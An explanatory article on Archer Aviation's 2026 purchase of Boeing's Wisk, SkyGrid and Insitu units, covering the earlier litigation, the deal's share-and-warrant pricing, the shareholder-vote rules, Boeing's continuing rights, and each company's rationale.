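# Archer Aviation's purchase of Wisk, SkyGrid and Insitu from Boeing, and its plans for physical AI

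## The companies involved and how the sale came about

Archer Aviation, of San Jose, California, develops electric air taxis. On 9 August 2026 it signed an agreement to buy three subsidiaries from the aircraft maker Boeing: Wisk Aero, which develops self-flying passenger aircraft; SkyGrid, which writes software for managing air traffic; and Insitu, which builds drones for armed forces. Archer and Boeing announced the agreement the next day. The sale closed on 1 December 2026, when Archer paid Boeing in Archer shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price). The shares made Boeing Archer's largest shareholder.

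Wisk and Archer once fought each other in court, and Wisk then supplied Archer for a while. Much of the deal's structure comes from that history.

### Archer and Midnight

Adam Goldstein founded Archer and is its chief executive. The company's main product is Midnight, an electric vertical takeoff and landing (eVTOL) aircraft. Midnight carries a pilot and four passengers, cruises at up to 150 miles an hour and has a range of up to 100 miles, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Completes eVTOL, Drone Sale to Archer* (2026). Its demonstration flights have been much shorter. In July 2026, a Midnight flew from Salinas to Monterey, California, and back. Each leg took about nine minutes, compared with more than 35 by car, as Goldstein wrote in Archer Aviation's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

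Midnight cannot enter ordinary commercial passenger service until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. Goldstein said in August that Midnight was in the fourth and last phase of that process, but Archer gave investors no new date. The trade publication Aviation International News put the target at 2026 or 2027 in *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing* (2026). In November Archer announced that the FAA had granted it a narrower certificate, for market surveys, and said it would start piloted flights in Los Angeles within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026). Midnight still had no type certificate when the Boeing sale closed.

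Archer had been expanding its business for a year before the Boeing deal. In August 2025 it bought intellectual property and composites know-how from Overair, an eVTOL developer, and that October it bought the patents of Lilium, another eVTOL developer. In July 2026 Archer and the defence company Anduril unveiled an uncrewed hybrid-electric aircraft in two versions, Thunder for military missions and Halo for commercial ones. AIN noted that neither had flown by the time of the August announcement. Also in July, Archer announced ZEE, a foundation model for aviation (a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks).

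Goldstein's letter to shareholders gave a reason for each purchase. Wisk's engineers and flight software would speed up Halo and Thunder, Insitu would bring in revenue at once, and SkyGrid's traffic software would go together with ZEE. These reasons barely involve Midnight, which he called core to the company's mission. Archer's case for the deal rests mostly on defence and software rather than on merging two air taxi makers.

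### The three businesses

According to Archer's letter, Google co-founder Larry Page founded Wisk in 2010, while AIN reports that it began in 2019 as a joint venture between Boeing and Kitty Hawk, another aircraft developer. The dates are compatible because the development programme is older than the joint venture that took it over. Boeing became sole owner in May 2023. Wisk's current aircraft, Generation 6, has four seats and no pilot aboard, and first flew in December 2025. Around it, Wisk has built a flight-control computer, a set of sensors and a radar, all intended for civil certification and possible military use. Archer says Wisk has more than 700 patent assets.

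According to the joint press release, Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026), Wisk has carried out more than 1,700 flight tests over six generations of aircraft. The shareholder letter gives the same figure in hours. "Tests" is probably right, since Boeing's annual report for 2025, which the magazine Airways cites, lists more than 1,750 tests.

Boeing formed SkyGrid in 2018 as a joint venture with SparkCognition, a company in Austin, Texas, to develop an airspace management system using AI and blockchain. SkyGrid later added very local weather data and released an app that let drone operators plan missions. It now offers ground-based software for coordinating air traffic that works with aircraft of any make. This matters to a company with self-flying aircraft because the onboard software can only fly the aircraft, and, as Airways points out, operating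 many of them also requires route authorisation, fleet supervision and communication with the rest of the airspace system. Boeing folded SkyGrid into Wisk in mid-2025, so SkyGrid was sold as part of Wisk and did not sign the purchase agreement as a separate party.

Insitu, of Bingen, Washington, differs from Wisk and SkyGrid in that it has long sold a finished product. Boeing bought it outright in 2008, before either of the other two existed. It makes two families of uncrewed aircraft for surveillance and reconnaissance. The smaller, ScanEagle, can fly for more than 18 hours with up to 17 pounds of cameras and other payload. The larger, Integrator, which Insitu built for the US Navy and Marine Corps, can fly for up to 27.5 hours and carry up to 50 pounds. Insitu has customers in 35 countries and, by Archer's account, makes a profit on more than $200 million of revenue a year.

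The counts of Insitu's aircraft also differ. Insitu has manufactured and fielded more than 3,500 aircraft according to the press release, and produced about 4,100 according to the shareholder letter. The difference may be aircraft that Insitu built but never fielded, or one figure may be older.

The press release attributes "nearly two million" flight hours to the three businesses combined, but the shareholder letter attributes nearly two million to Insitu alone, over more than 175,000 flights. That averages about eleven hours a flight, which is consistent with long-endurance surveillance drones. Even if Wisk's 1,700 were hours, they would make up less than 0.1% of the total. Almost all the flight experience Archer acquired therefore comes from small military drones rather than passenger aircraft. Goldstein has called Insitu's record one of the largest datasets of its kind and key to Archer's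 autonomy work, but it is not yet clear how much of it applies to air taxis.

### What "physical AI" means

Archer and Boeing describe the combination as an "end-to-end physical AI platform". Physical AI perceives, predicts or controls things in the physical world, such as aircraft. Wisk's flight software fits this definition because it is meant to control an aircraft with people in it. ZEE also fits because it makes predictions about the physical world. "End-to-end" presumably means that one owner now has the aircraft, the software on board and the software on the ground.

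"Physical AI" is also a marketing label that companies use loosely. The joint press release uses the phrase "end-to-end physical AI platform" three times without defining it. Fenwick, the law firm that advised Archer, described Boeing itself as a "global aerospace innovation and physical AI company", a description broad enough to cover almost any maker of modern aircraft. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm on Archer's side, repeated the press release's wording, including "groundbreaking". In the trade press, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Archer Aviation to Acquire Boeing's Wisk, SkyGrid and Insitu* was more careful, keeping "physical AI" in quotation marks and attributing the description to Archer.

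Readers can learn little from the label "physical AI" about what the software can do, though none of this makes the label false. Much of what Archer bought, including Insitu's production lines and field support, would be worth just as much if it were called something else.

### From lawsuit to partnership

In April 2021 Wisk, which Boeing and Kitty Hawk then jointly owned, sued Archer in the federal court for the Northern District of California, accusing it of trade secret theft and patent infringement. Wisk said that an engineer had taken thousands of its files when leaving for Archer. It also alleged that Maker, a two-seat demonstrator Archer had built, copied the patented design of Wisk's sixth-generation aircraft, which Wisk had not yet shown in public.

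In response to the patent claim, Archer said Wisk had filed its patent application only after learning of Archer's tiltrotor design at a recruitment meeting. Archer also brought counterclaims and separate litigation involving Boeing, according to Airways.

Federal prosecutors looked into the engineer's conduct and declined to bring charges in February 2023. Their decision helped Archer's reputation more than its legal position, since a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal one. The parties settled the civil case in August 2023, a few days before the trial was due to begin.

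Wisk, Archer and Boeing announced that the settlement ended their federal and state cases but did not disclose the terms, according to the financial news site TipRanks. AIN has since reported the main terms. Archer handed over just over 13 million of its shares, with a nominal value of $73 million. Boeing invested an undisclosed sum in Archer as part of a $215 million funding round, and the companies said the money would support the integration of Wisk's technology into Archer's aircraft. Archer also promised to make Wisk the exclusive provider of autonomy technology for future variants of its aircraft.

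Air Data News describes the promise as covering future autonomous variants, so it did not affect the piloted Midnight. If Archer had decided to remove the pilot, it would have had to rely on a supplier that Boeing wholly owned and that was developing its own pilotless air taxi. Buying Wisk removed this dependence. It also left Archer with two air taxi designs, and when the deal was announced neither company said whether Generation 6 would continue as a separate aircraft.

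### Why Boeing sold

Boeing has been selling businesses outside its main lines of work since Kelly Ortberg became chief executive. In 2025 it sold Digital Aviation Solutions, its navigation and flight-planning unit, which included Jeppesen and ForeFlight, to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo for about $10.5 billion in cash. The sale to Archer is part of the same effort, but Boeing took no cash and kept a stake in Archer.

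Other established manufacturers had already pulled back from air taxis. Textron wound down its Nexus programme, and Airbus Helicopters paused CityAirbus NextGen. The main exception is the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, which backs Eve.

Some people in the industry believe that Boeing was never very interested in the air taxi business and kept Wisk as an incubator for autonomous flight systems for its future airliners. Brian Yutko, who ran Wisk from February 2023 to May 2025 and is now Boeing's vice president for commercial aircraft product development, rejected that view at the Farnborough air show in July 2026. He argued that a company must make an earnest attempt to reach the market for its technology to succeed.

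The terms of the sale fit the incubator reading fairly well. Boeing gave up the air taxi programme but kept access to Wisk's core autonomy technology for its own commercial and military aircraft through a cross-license. AIN did not find the text of that license among the exhibits to Archer's August filing. But a company that had sincerely wanted to build air taxis and then changed its mind would have wanted the same terms, so they do not show that Yutko is wrong.

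### From signing to closing

Archer Aviation's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which disclosed the agreement to the US securities regulator, lists the conditions for closing the sale. The companies had to wait for the period that US antitrust law imposes on large mergers to end, obtain approvals under national security and foreign investment laws, and get the New York Stock Exchange to list the new shares. Either side could terminate the agreement if the sale had not closed by 9 May 2027, subject to a three-month extension if only the regulatory conditions remained unmet.

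Two of the withdrawal rights in the agreement show what the parties were worried about. Boeing could withdraw if Archer's enterprise value (roughly, the market value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) stayed below a set minimum for a set time. Archer could withdraw if something went badly wrong at the businesses it was buying, but not because of a crash, failure or defect of Wisk's Generation 6 aircraft, so it bore that risk from the day it signed.

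The antitrust waiting period ended at 11:59 p.m. on 18 September, according to secwatch.observer's *Archer clears HSR waiting period for Boeing acquisition of Wisk, Insitu, SkyGrid* (2026), an automated summary of a later Archer filing. Other approvals took longer. On 9 November Goldstein told investors that only one of "nearly 20 governmental and third-party approvals" was outstanding and that he now expected to close well before the end of the year, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation deal close is coming sooner than year-end* (2026). That is a lot of approvals for a purchase of this size, partly because, according to Baker McKenzie, the businesses had to be separated from Boeing in several countries at once, including the United States, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Insitu's military customers probably added to the number.

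The sale closed about three weeks after Goldstein's remark, except for Boeing Emirates, Insitu's affiliate in Abu Dhabi, which handles drone sales and support in the region. It will move to Archer only when regulators in the United Arab Emirates agree. Archer expects approval in the coming months, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing's Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). The country also matters to Archer because the company has spent two years preparing to launch air taxi service there.

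### After the closing

Archer announced the new organisation on 2 December. Wisk and SkyGrid go straight into its air taxi and AI unit, while Insitu will run more independently. That is sensible for a business that already works, but it partly separates the people building the AI from the main source of revenue and flight data. Boeing will continue to provide certain services to the acquired companies for a limited time, at cost. Archer added a seventh board seat for Boeing's nominee, Yutko, and made Priya Gupta its permanent finance chief after more than two years in an acting role, according to secwatch.observer's *Archer closes Boeing Wisk/Insitu/SkyGrid deal* (2026). Yutko took charge of Wisk while Archer was still fighting it in court.

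The announcement also mentioned consolidating overlapping functions, without saying whether people would lose their jobs. A day later, on 3 December, Archer told staff that it was cutting about 20% of the combined workforce, and it disclosed the cuts in a filing on 4 December. It expects to finish them in the first quarter of 2027, at a cost of $20 million to $30 million, and to save $150 million to $190 million a year in pay and benefits (Ehsan, 2026, *Archer Aviation Is Laying Off 20% of Its Workforce*).

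Archer gave no headcount. Its last published figure, 1,660 at the end of 2025, covers Archer alone. A fifth of that would be about 330 people, but the total now includes three more companies, so the number of jobs affected is very likely higher. Eric Lentell, Archer's chief strategy officer, told Head (2026), in *Archer spares Insitu, trims Wisk workforce to manage cash burn*, that most of the affected jobs were in the United States and in areas where Archer's air taxi work overlapped with that of Wisk, including SkyGrid. He said Insitu was largely spared.

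In August Goldstein had presented Wisk's people as a large part of what Archer was paying for, and Boeing agreed not to recruit staff from the acquired companies for three years. Archer's job cuts at Wisk within days of taking ownership seem hard to reconcile with that, unless the autonomy engineers have moved to Halo and Thunder and the cuts have fallen on people developing a second air taxi alongside Midnight. Lentell's account suggests this is what happened, but it does not show how much of Wisk's autonomy team is left.

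## What Boeing received and how the price was set

In August, Archer and Boeing agreed on formulas for the payment instead of a fixed dollar price. By December, Archer's share price had fallen, which reduced the dollar value of what Boeing was due under those formulas. Boeing received newly issued Archer shares, worth about $545 million on the day of closing, and two warrants that let it buy more shares starting in December 2027. The warrants are harder to value, but they were probably worth less than $60 million when Archer issued them.

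### The shares

According to Archer Aviation's August filing, the purchase agreement entitled Boeing to Class A shares (the kind that trades on the New York Stock Exchange) equal to 19.75% of those outstanding just before closing. This came to 155,306,835 shares, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the December filing.

Archer issued Boeing 19.75 new shares for every 100 that already existed. Boeing therefore got 19.75 out of every 119.75 shares, or about 16.5% of the company, as Airways pointed out before the closing. AIN (2026) wrote in August that Boeing would get "just under one-fifth" of Archer, and Zag Daily's *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing's Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid* (2026) put the stake at "nearly 20%" in December. Both figures are too high because the new shares also count towards the total.

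Dividing Boeing's shares by 0.1975 implies that Archer had about 786.4 million Class A shares before closing and 941.7 million after it. Archer Aviation's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 759.6 million shares on 6 May, so the count would have had to grow by about 3.5% in seven months, which is plausible.

Two clauses in the formula could have reduced the number of shares Boeing received. The first set a target for the cash that the three businesses would hold at closing, net of debt and deal expenses. Any shortfall reduced the number of shares, while any excess cash went to Boeing. The second let Archer exclude from the share count some shares issued to raise money before closing. If either clause reduced Boeing's shares, Archer had more than 786.4 million shares beforehand, and Boeing's new shares make up slightly less than 16.5% of the company.

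Any Archer shares Boeing kept from before this deal would raise its stake above the 16.5% it received in the deal. Boeing took part in Archer's share sale in August 2023, as Archer announced at the time, and Archer handed over about 13 million shares in a legal settlement that month. If Boeing still had all 13 million, its total would be about 17.9%, plus whatever it kept from the share sale.

Archer's shares closed at $6.26 on 10 August, the day of the announcement, and at $3.51 on 1 December. AIN calculated that Boeing's block was worth about $972 million at the first price and $545 million at the second, a fall of 44%. Boeing received $427 million less for the same three businesses because the agreement promised it a percentage of Archer rather than a fixed amount of money. Archer's other shareholders gave up the same fraction of the company as they would have at $6.26. They did not benefit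 from the lower price, since the shares they kept fell by the same proportion.

### The warrants

The warrants, by contrast, cover more shares when Archer's share price is lower. Each covers $100 million worth of shares at the average price, weighted by trading volume, over the five trading days before closing. According to the December filing, each warrant covers 32,266,391 shares, which implies an average price of about $3.10. At the August price of $6.26, each would have covered only about 16 million shares, or about half as many.

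Boeing also benefited slightly from the timing. Archer closed at $3.51 on the day of the sale, about 13% above the average of the preceding five days. If the share count had been based on that close instead of the average, each warrant would have covered 28.5 million shares, nearly 4 million fewer.

The $100 million determines how many shares a warrant covers. It is neither the warrant's value nor a sum Boeing can claim from Archer. A warrant pays off only if Archer's share price rises above the exercise price, the price Boeing must pay for each share. Both warrants run from 1 December 2027. One has an exercise price of $13 and ends on 1 December 2029, and the other has an exercise price of $17.88 and ends on 1 December 2030. Archer's shares would have to rise to 3.7 times their closing-day price before the first was worth exercising, and to 5.1 times for the second.

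Boeing's gain from exercising is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the market price and the exercise price. The table shows this gain, in millions of dollars, at three possible share prices, alongside the value of Boeing's 155.3 million ordinary deal shares.

| Archer share price | Gain on $13 warrant | Gain on $17.88 warrant | Total gain on warrants | Value of the 155.3 million shares |
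|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,553 |
| $15 | 64.5 | 0 | 64.5 | 2,330 |
| $20 | 225.9 | 68.4 | 294.3 | 3,106 |

Boeing's return depends far more on its Archer shares than on its warrants. Even if Archer's stock rose to $20, nearly six times its price at closing, the warrants would be worth less than a tenth as much as the shares.

A warrant that would pay nothing today still has some value, because the share price may rise before it expires. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing options, gives a rough estimate of that value. With an assumed annual volatility of 60% to 80% for Archer's share price and an assumed interest rate of 4%, the two warrants together were worth about $25 million to $60 million at the closing-day price. The formula ignores complications such as the new shares that Archer would issue. The same method gives about $45 million to $75 million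 for the smaller warrants that Boeing would have received at $6.26. Doubling the number of shares did not make up for the fall in the share price, because the exercise prices stayed at $13 and $17.88.

With this estimate added to the value of the shares, the total payment was worth roughly $570 million to $600 million on 1 December, not counting any excess cash that went to Boeing.

### The 19.9% cap

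Boeing cannot exercise its two warrants to the extent that doing so would bring it to 19.9% or more of Archer's Class A shares or voting power. Without this cap, exercising both in full for cash would leave Boeing with 219.8 million of about 1,006 million shares, or roughly 22% of Archer, if Archer issued no other shares in the meantime. Archer would receive about $996 million from a full cash exercise.

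Boeing could exercise the whole $13 warrant and stay under the cap, at about 19.3%. It would reach the cap after buying roughly 40 million of the 64.5 million shares that the two warrants cover.

Boeing can also choose a cashless exercise, in which it pays nothing and receives shares equal in value to its gain. At a share price of $20, Boeing would gain $294.3 million and receive about 14.7 million new shares, leaving it with 17.8% of the company. With a cashless exercise, the cap would take effect only if Archer's share price passed $40.

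Boeing alone can waive the cap, so it does not protect Archer's other shareholders from a larger Boeing stake. The cap probably exists for Boeing's convenience, possibly for accounting reasons. US rules generally presume that an owner of 20% or more of a company has significant influence over it, which changes how the owner reports the investment.

### The stock exchange's rule and the shareholder vote

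The figure of 19.75% makes sense given a New York Stock Exchange rule that requires a listed company to get its shareholders' approval before it issues shares equal to 20% or more of those already outstanding, or carrying 20% or more of the existing voting power. Both the rule and the purchase agreement base the percentage on the total before the new shares are issued. Boeing's block was about 2 million shares below the threshold.

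Some sales of shares for cash are exempt from the vote, but Archer was paying for an acquisition. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2021), the vote is meant to protect shareholders when a transaction may dilute them by reducing their percentage of the company. The exchange is stricter about non-cash issues to directors, officers and holders of at least 5%, which need a vote above 1%. Boeing's older holding was presumably below 5%, since otherwise Archer would have needed a vote on the main block too.

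The deal could close without a vote by Archer's shareholders, even though it reduced their ownership of the company by about a sixth. That is legal and quite common, but the choice of 19.75% is hard to explain except as a way to stay just below the level that would have required a vote.

The warrants do need a shareholder vote. The exchange's rule also counts securities that the holder can exchange for shares, and the deal shares and warrants together come to 28% of Archer's share total before the deal. So the companies agreed that Boeing cannot exercise the warrants for the first year and that Archer must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to win approval. Archer has to call a special meeting within 60 days of closing, by 30 January 2027. It may take 90 days if an annual meeting with the question on its agenda falls within that period, but Archer held its last annual meeting in June.

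If shareholders have not approved the warrants by 1 December 2027, Boeing will automatically receive replacements that have the same exercise prices and expiry dates but pay out in cash instead of shares. If shareholders approve the warrants later, any replacements Boeing has not exercised will turn back into ordinary warrants.

Archer would therefore still owe Boeing if shareholders voted no. At a share price of $20, it would have to pay up to $294 million in cash, whereas a yes vote would let it issue 14.7 million shares instead, about 1.5% of the company. Archer would also lose the chance that Boeing might exercise the warrants for cash, which could bring in as much as $996 million. Shareholders who dislike dilution might still prefer the cash version, particularly if they doubt that Archer's shares will ever reach $13, since neither version costs anything if they don't. But Archer spends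 more than it earns, so the cash version looks worse if the shares do reach $13, and the vote gives shareholders little leverage over Boeing.

### How firmly Boeing has committed itself

In his August letter to shareholders, Archer Aviation's chief executive, Adam Goldstein, presented the structure of the deal as evidence of Boeing's commitment. He pointed out that Boeing was taking only stock, had accepted a ban on selling it, and had promised to invest more. The deal does include all three terms, but the selling ban and the investment promise are weaker than they sound.

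Boeing may not sell or transfer the deal shares until 1 December 2027, but it may hedge them or pledge them as collateral as long as no shares have to change hands before then. For example, Boeing could sign a contract with a bank that pays out if Archer's share price falls, and settle it in cash or after the ban ends. Boeing would keep the shares and their votes but pass much of the financial risk to the bank. The bank would normally protect itself by borrowing Archer shares and selling them, so some selling pressure could reach the market despite the one-year ban. Exceptions of this kind are common, and there is no sign that Boeing has used this one.

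Archer has also agreed to register Boeing's shares and warrants with the US securities regulator, which should allow Boeing to sell them as soon as the sale ban ends. Boeing received them in a private placement, so it cannot freely resell them to the public until they are registered. Archer must file within ten days of closing and try to have the registration in force by the end of December, or by 30 January if the regulator reviews it. If Archer misses its deadlines, it owes Boeing a fee, though the fee lapses if the registration takes effect before the sale ban ends.

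Archer may require Boeing, once, to invest up to $55 million more in new shares. It can do so only until 31 March 2027, and only alongside a share offering that it expects to raise at least $400 million from other investors. Boeing would pay the lowest price that any of those investors paid. Boeing's share purchase also depends on the shareholder vote, so Archer would have to win the vote and arrange the offering within four months of closing.

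The 20% rule is probably also why a vote is needed here. At $3.51 a share, $55 million would buy 15.7 million shares, and adding them to the original block would bring Boeing's new shares to 21.7% of the old total. The companies evidently saw this problem, because they planned to ask the exchange to confirm that it would not add the two issues together. Even if the exchange agrees, a second rule may apply. Because Boeing is now a large shareholder, Archer needs shareholder approval to sell it more than 1% of the company for cash below a minimum price based on recent trading. Boeing might pay less than that minimum, since buyers in large share offerings often get a discount.

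If Archer raises $400 million at $3.51 a share and Boeing buys its full $55 million, Boeing's stake, counting its deal shares and the new purchase, would still fall from 16.5% to about 16.0%. The commitment could help Archer sell an offering, since other investors may be reassured that Boeing is buying at the same price. Archer decides whether to use it.

Boeing could withdraw before closing if Archer's enterprise value stayed below an agreed minimum. This was Boeing's main protection against a fall in Archer's share price, since the formula would not give it more shares to make up for one. Once Archer notified Boeing that its enterprise value had stayed below the minimum for long enough, Boeing had five business days to withdraw.

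Archer's filing does not give the minimum, but a rough calculation suggests that the clause could have mattered. At $6.26 a share, 786.4 million shares were worth about $4.9 billion. Subtracting the $1.6 billion of cash and short-term investments that Archer held at the end of June leaves an enterprise value of about $3.3 billion, ignoring debt. At $3.10 a share, the result is about $0.8 billion. The share price halved, but the enterprise value fell by about three-quarters because the calculation holds cash constant. Archer spent some of that cash in the meantime, so the true figure in November was higher. Either Archer stayed above the minimum, or Boeing could have left and went ahead anyway. The second would be better evidence of commitment than anything in Goldstein's list, but nothing in the December filing's summary suggests that it happened.

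### What protects Archer

Archer agreed to give Boeing shares before audited accounts for the three businesses were available, and Boeing has until 30 January 2027 to provide them. Boeing's statements about the businesses in the contract remain in force for 18 months after closing, until June 2028. Each company agreed to compensate the other for breaches, up to a limit, so Archer has some recourse if it learns, from the accounts or otherwise, that Boeing misdescribed the businesses.

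The parties took out an insurance policy that covers false statements in the contract, and Archer must claim on it for as long as it can before turning to Boeing. This arrangement is common in company sales, and here it also spares Archer from pursuing its own largest shareholder over every mistake.

None of this helps Archer if the businesses were as Boeing described but do badly. The number of shares does not depend on Insitu's future sales or on whether Wisk's Generation 6 aircraft gets approval to carry passengers.

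### Boeing's continuing rights

Boeing may nominate one member of Archer's board. It first nominated Brian Yutko, the former head of Wisk. Boeing's agreement with Archer required Archer to put him in the group of directors with the longest time left to serve, and his term runs until the 2029 annual meeting. He has one of seven votes, or about 14%, slightly less than Boeing's share of the company. He has waived his pay as a director.

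Boeing keeps the right to propose a director as long as it owns at least 10% of the number of Class A shares that existed just before closing, or about 78.6 million shares on the count implied by the formula. Any shares Boeing buys through the warrants count toward this threshold. Boeing could sell almost half its deal shares after December 2027 and keep the right. Because the threshold is a fixed number of shares, Archer cannot remove the right by issuing more shares to other people. The threshold equals 8.3% of the company today and could fall to 6% or 7% after a few more large share offerings.

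The board seat could create conflicts of interest because Yutko still works for Boeing, which is also Archer's licensee and service supplier. Exchange rules that the SEC approved in 2021 require Archer's audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions in advance and block any that go against the interests of the company and its shareholders. These rules should cover significant new contracts with Boeing, but they don't affect the ones that Archer signed as part of the deal.

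The technology licence is probably the most valuable of these rights to Boeing. Each company granted the other a worldwide licence to certain intellectual property, with restrictions on its use. Boeing therefore keeps its access to Wisk's technology, while Archer now pays for the engineers who develop it. Archer gets access to some Boeing technology in return, but not exclusive control of what it bought. A competitor that wanted exclusive use of a self-flying system would have paid less for Wisk on these terms. The August filing does not specify the restrictions, so it is hard to judge how much of Wisk's technology Boeing can use, or whether the licence covers improvements that Archer makes later.

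Boeing and Archer also announced an "ongoing" collaboration in August, without naming a joint project. Boeing is temporarily providing the three businesses with largely the same services as before the sale, and they will provide a smaller set of services to Boeing in return. To prevent a dispute over the details from delaying the sale, the companies agreed to be bound by a short list of terms if they didn't finish the full contract in time.

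For three years, until 1 December 2029, Boeing may not solicit "continuing" employees of the acquired businesses or encourage them to leave, subject to customary exceptions. An engineer who loses a job at Wisk in the cuts that Archer announced two days after closing is presumably no longer a continuing employee. If so, Boeing can hire back the people Archer lets go, and it already has a licence to technology that some of them built. Both companies must also keep each other's confidential information secret, indefinitely in the case of trade secrets.

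## What supporters and critics of the deal argue

Brian Yutko, the Boeing vice president who now also sits on Archer's board, called the deal a "win-win" in Boeing's August announcement, and Archer's chief executive, Adam Goldstein, used the same phrase with investors that day. Both companies can benefit if the three businesses are worth more to Archer than to Boeing, and Goldstein argues that they are. Most of the doubts on record are about whether Archer can absorb the businesses while paying for everything else it is developing.

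### Archer's case

Goldstein's argument is partly about size. On Archer Aviation's (2026) earnings call on 10 August, he said that Boeing concentrates on very large programmes, such as the 737 airliner and the F-47 fighter, and that Insitu could grow fivefold with minimal effect on Boeing. That is hard to dispute, since Insitu's revenue of just over $200 million a year is well under 1% of Boeing's. Archer's own revenue was $5.1 million in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026), which is about a tenth of Insitu's quarterly average. Goldstein made a similar point about SkyGrid, whose market he expects to start small and become very valuable. The difference in size explains why Boeing might have neglected the two businesses, but it doesn't show that Archer will run them better.

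Wisk has no product on the market, but Goldstein wants its engineers and flight software for Halo and Thunder, the uncrewed aircraft that Archer is developing with Anduril. He plans to "deploy and harden" the technology on those aircraft, then move it to the air taxi once the FAA is ready to certify self-flying passenger aircraft. He told investors that developing the same technology in-house would have taken Archer far longer.

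Archer is starting with the military version because approval is simpler. Tom Muniz, another Archer executive, said on the call that the first aircraft would have a military airworthiness approval, and that Archer would then work towards civil markets. He expected a first flight in 2027, deliveries in 2029 and larger numbers from 2030. Priya Gupta, Archer's finance chief, put the total market for Halo and Thunder at more than $100 billion over the coming decades. That estimate includes what customers might spend with Archer's competitors, and Archer still has to win a military contract for the aircraft.

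Archer's engineers also put the code that flies Midnight, its piloted air taxi, into a simulation of Halo, and Muniz said Halo "flew beautifully" without any control design of its own. Reusing code this way supports Archer's claim that it can develop several aircraft cheaply. It also suggests that Archer didn't need Wisk just to keep Halo stable in the air. Wisk's more important contribution is probably the technology that replaces a pilot's judgement. Archer's August shareholder letter lists sensors for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, precision landing, and tools for checking that flight software behaves as intended.

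Insitu's part in the plan is mainly financial. Goldstein told investors that cash from defence would make Archer profitable sooner and reduce the number of new shares it had to issue. Gupta expected Insitu to pay for itself and perhaps offset spending elsewhere, if Archer could make it grow. By November Goldstein was putting more weight on that growth, saying Archer's goal for 2027 was "to rapidly grow Insitu's revenue base" so that it could meaningfully offset the cost of bringing Midnight to market, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026).

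He expects growth because Insitu's present revenue largely reflects sales made years ago. Armed forces now want more surveillance drones, he said, including new kinds that Insitu could build with Archer's experience of vertical takeoff. To reassure investors about spending, Goldstein wrote that he had told his team to combine the companies in a way that would "not structurally increase our overall cash burn", and Gupta said she expected cash burn to stay relatively flat. The word "structurally" leaves room for one-off costs, such as severance pay.

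Archer plans to combine SkyGrid's airspace software with ZEE, Archer's AI model for aviation. Goldstein pointed out that more than three million people a day fly through American airspace, which relies on decades-old systems, with data scattered between cockpits and control towers. He thinks ZEE can bring the data together and that the combination could become a "must have" product for air traffic management. He also wants to sell software to pilots and airlines. Gupta aimed for Archer's AI products to earn revenue and a profit as early as 2027. That is a short time for products that Goldstein said in August were at the stage of discussions and early deployments.

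Archer could have bought some of this technology from suppliers, and it had had an agreement since 2023 to get its autonomy technology from Wisk. The best argument for owning all of it is that work on one part can improve the others. Goldstein said Insitu's flight data would "feed directly" into Archer's autonomy work. Archer can then try the resulting software on Halo without negotiating with another company over who may use the data or whose aircraft the engineers work on first. The benefit depends on how useful data from small surveillance drones is to much larger aircraft.

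Apart from AI, Archer argues that Insitu gives it a working business even if Midnight's approval is delayed again. Goldstein told Andres Sheppard, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, that the market for passenger aircraft was very large but that it was hard to predict when and how fast it would grow. Gupta told investors, "We are not just an air taxi company anymore." Goldstein still expects civil aviation to be the larger market eventually, so the defence business is meant to support Archer until then rather than replace the air taxi.

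### Boeing's case

Boeing said it was selling so that it could direct its investment to its core businesses while still benefiting if Archer did well. Yutko added that Boeing would "capitalize" on two decades of investment by continuing to develop the technology for its own aircraft. He used to run Wisk, so he is well placed to know but not neutral. Goldstein said the deal came about mainly because of Archer's relationship with Boeing, especially with Yutko.

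Boeing has very probably not recovered what it spent on the three companies. The August announcement gave no total for that spending, but in January 2022 Boeing put another $450 million into Wisk, more than four-fifths of the value of its new Archer shares on the day of closing. That figure excludes the purchase of Insitu, Boeing's other funding for Wisk, and its spending on SkyGrid.

That doesn't make the sale a mistake, since Boeing could not have got the money back by keeping the businesses. The sale makes financial sense for Boeing if the shares, the warrants and the licence are worth more than the profits it would have made as owner, minus the further spending Wisk needed.

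Boeing's accounts will not settle this either. The company should report any gain or loss on the sale with its fourth-quarter results, which normally come out in late January. It may have booked an expected loss earlier, because US accounting rules require a company to write down a business held for sale if the price is likely to be below the value on its books. But companies generally count research as an expense when they pay for it, so years of development at Wisk may have left little on Boeing's books. Boeing could therefore report a gain and still have lost money on Wisk overall.

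Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, presented the $10.55 billion sale of Jeppesen and ForeFlight in 2025 as a way to focus on core businesses and strengthen the company's finances. In that sale, as in the Archer deal, Boeing kept the part most useful to its own aircraft, which was the digital maintenance and repair services. But that buyer paid in cash, whereas the Archer deal helps Boeing's finances mainly by ending its spending on Wisk and SkyGrid.

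Saving money doesn't explain Boeing's sale of Insitu very well, because Archer says Insitu is profitable. Boeing may have thought Insitu was too small to be worth managing. It may also have included Insitu because Archer, which was already losing money, could hardly have taken on Wisk's costs without additional revenue.

It is debatable whether Boeing has really left these businesses. It no longer runs them or pays for their development, and it has one of seven votes on Archer's board. It must keep its shares only until December 2027. Boeing's licence to Wisk's technology is more important for its own aircraft, and Boeing would presumably keep the licence after selling the shares.

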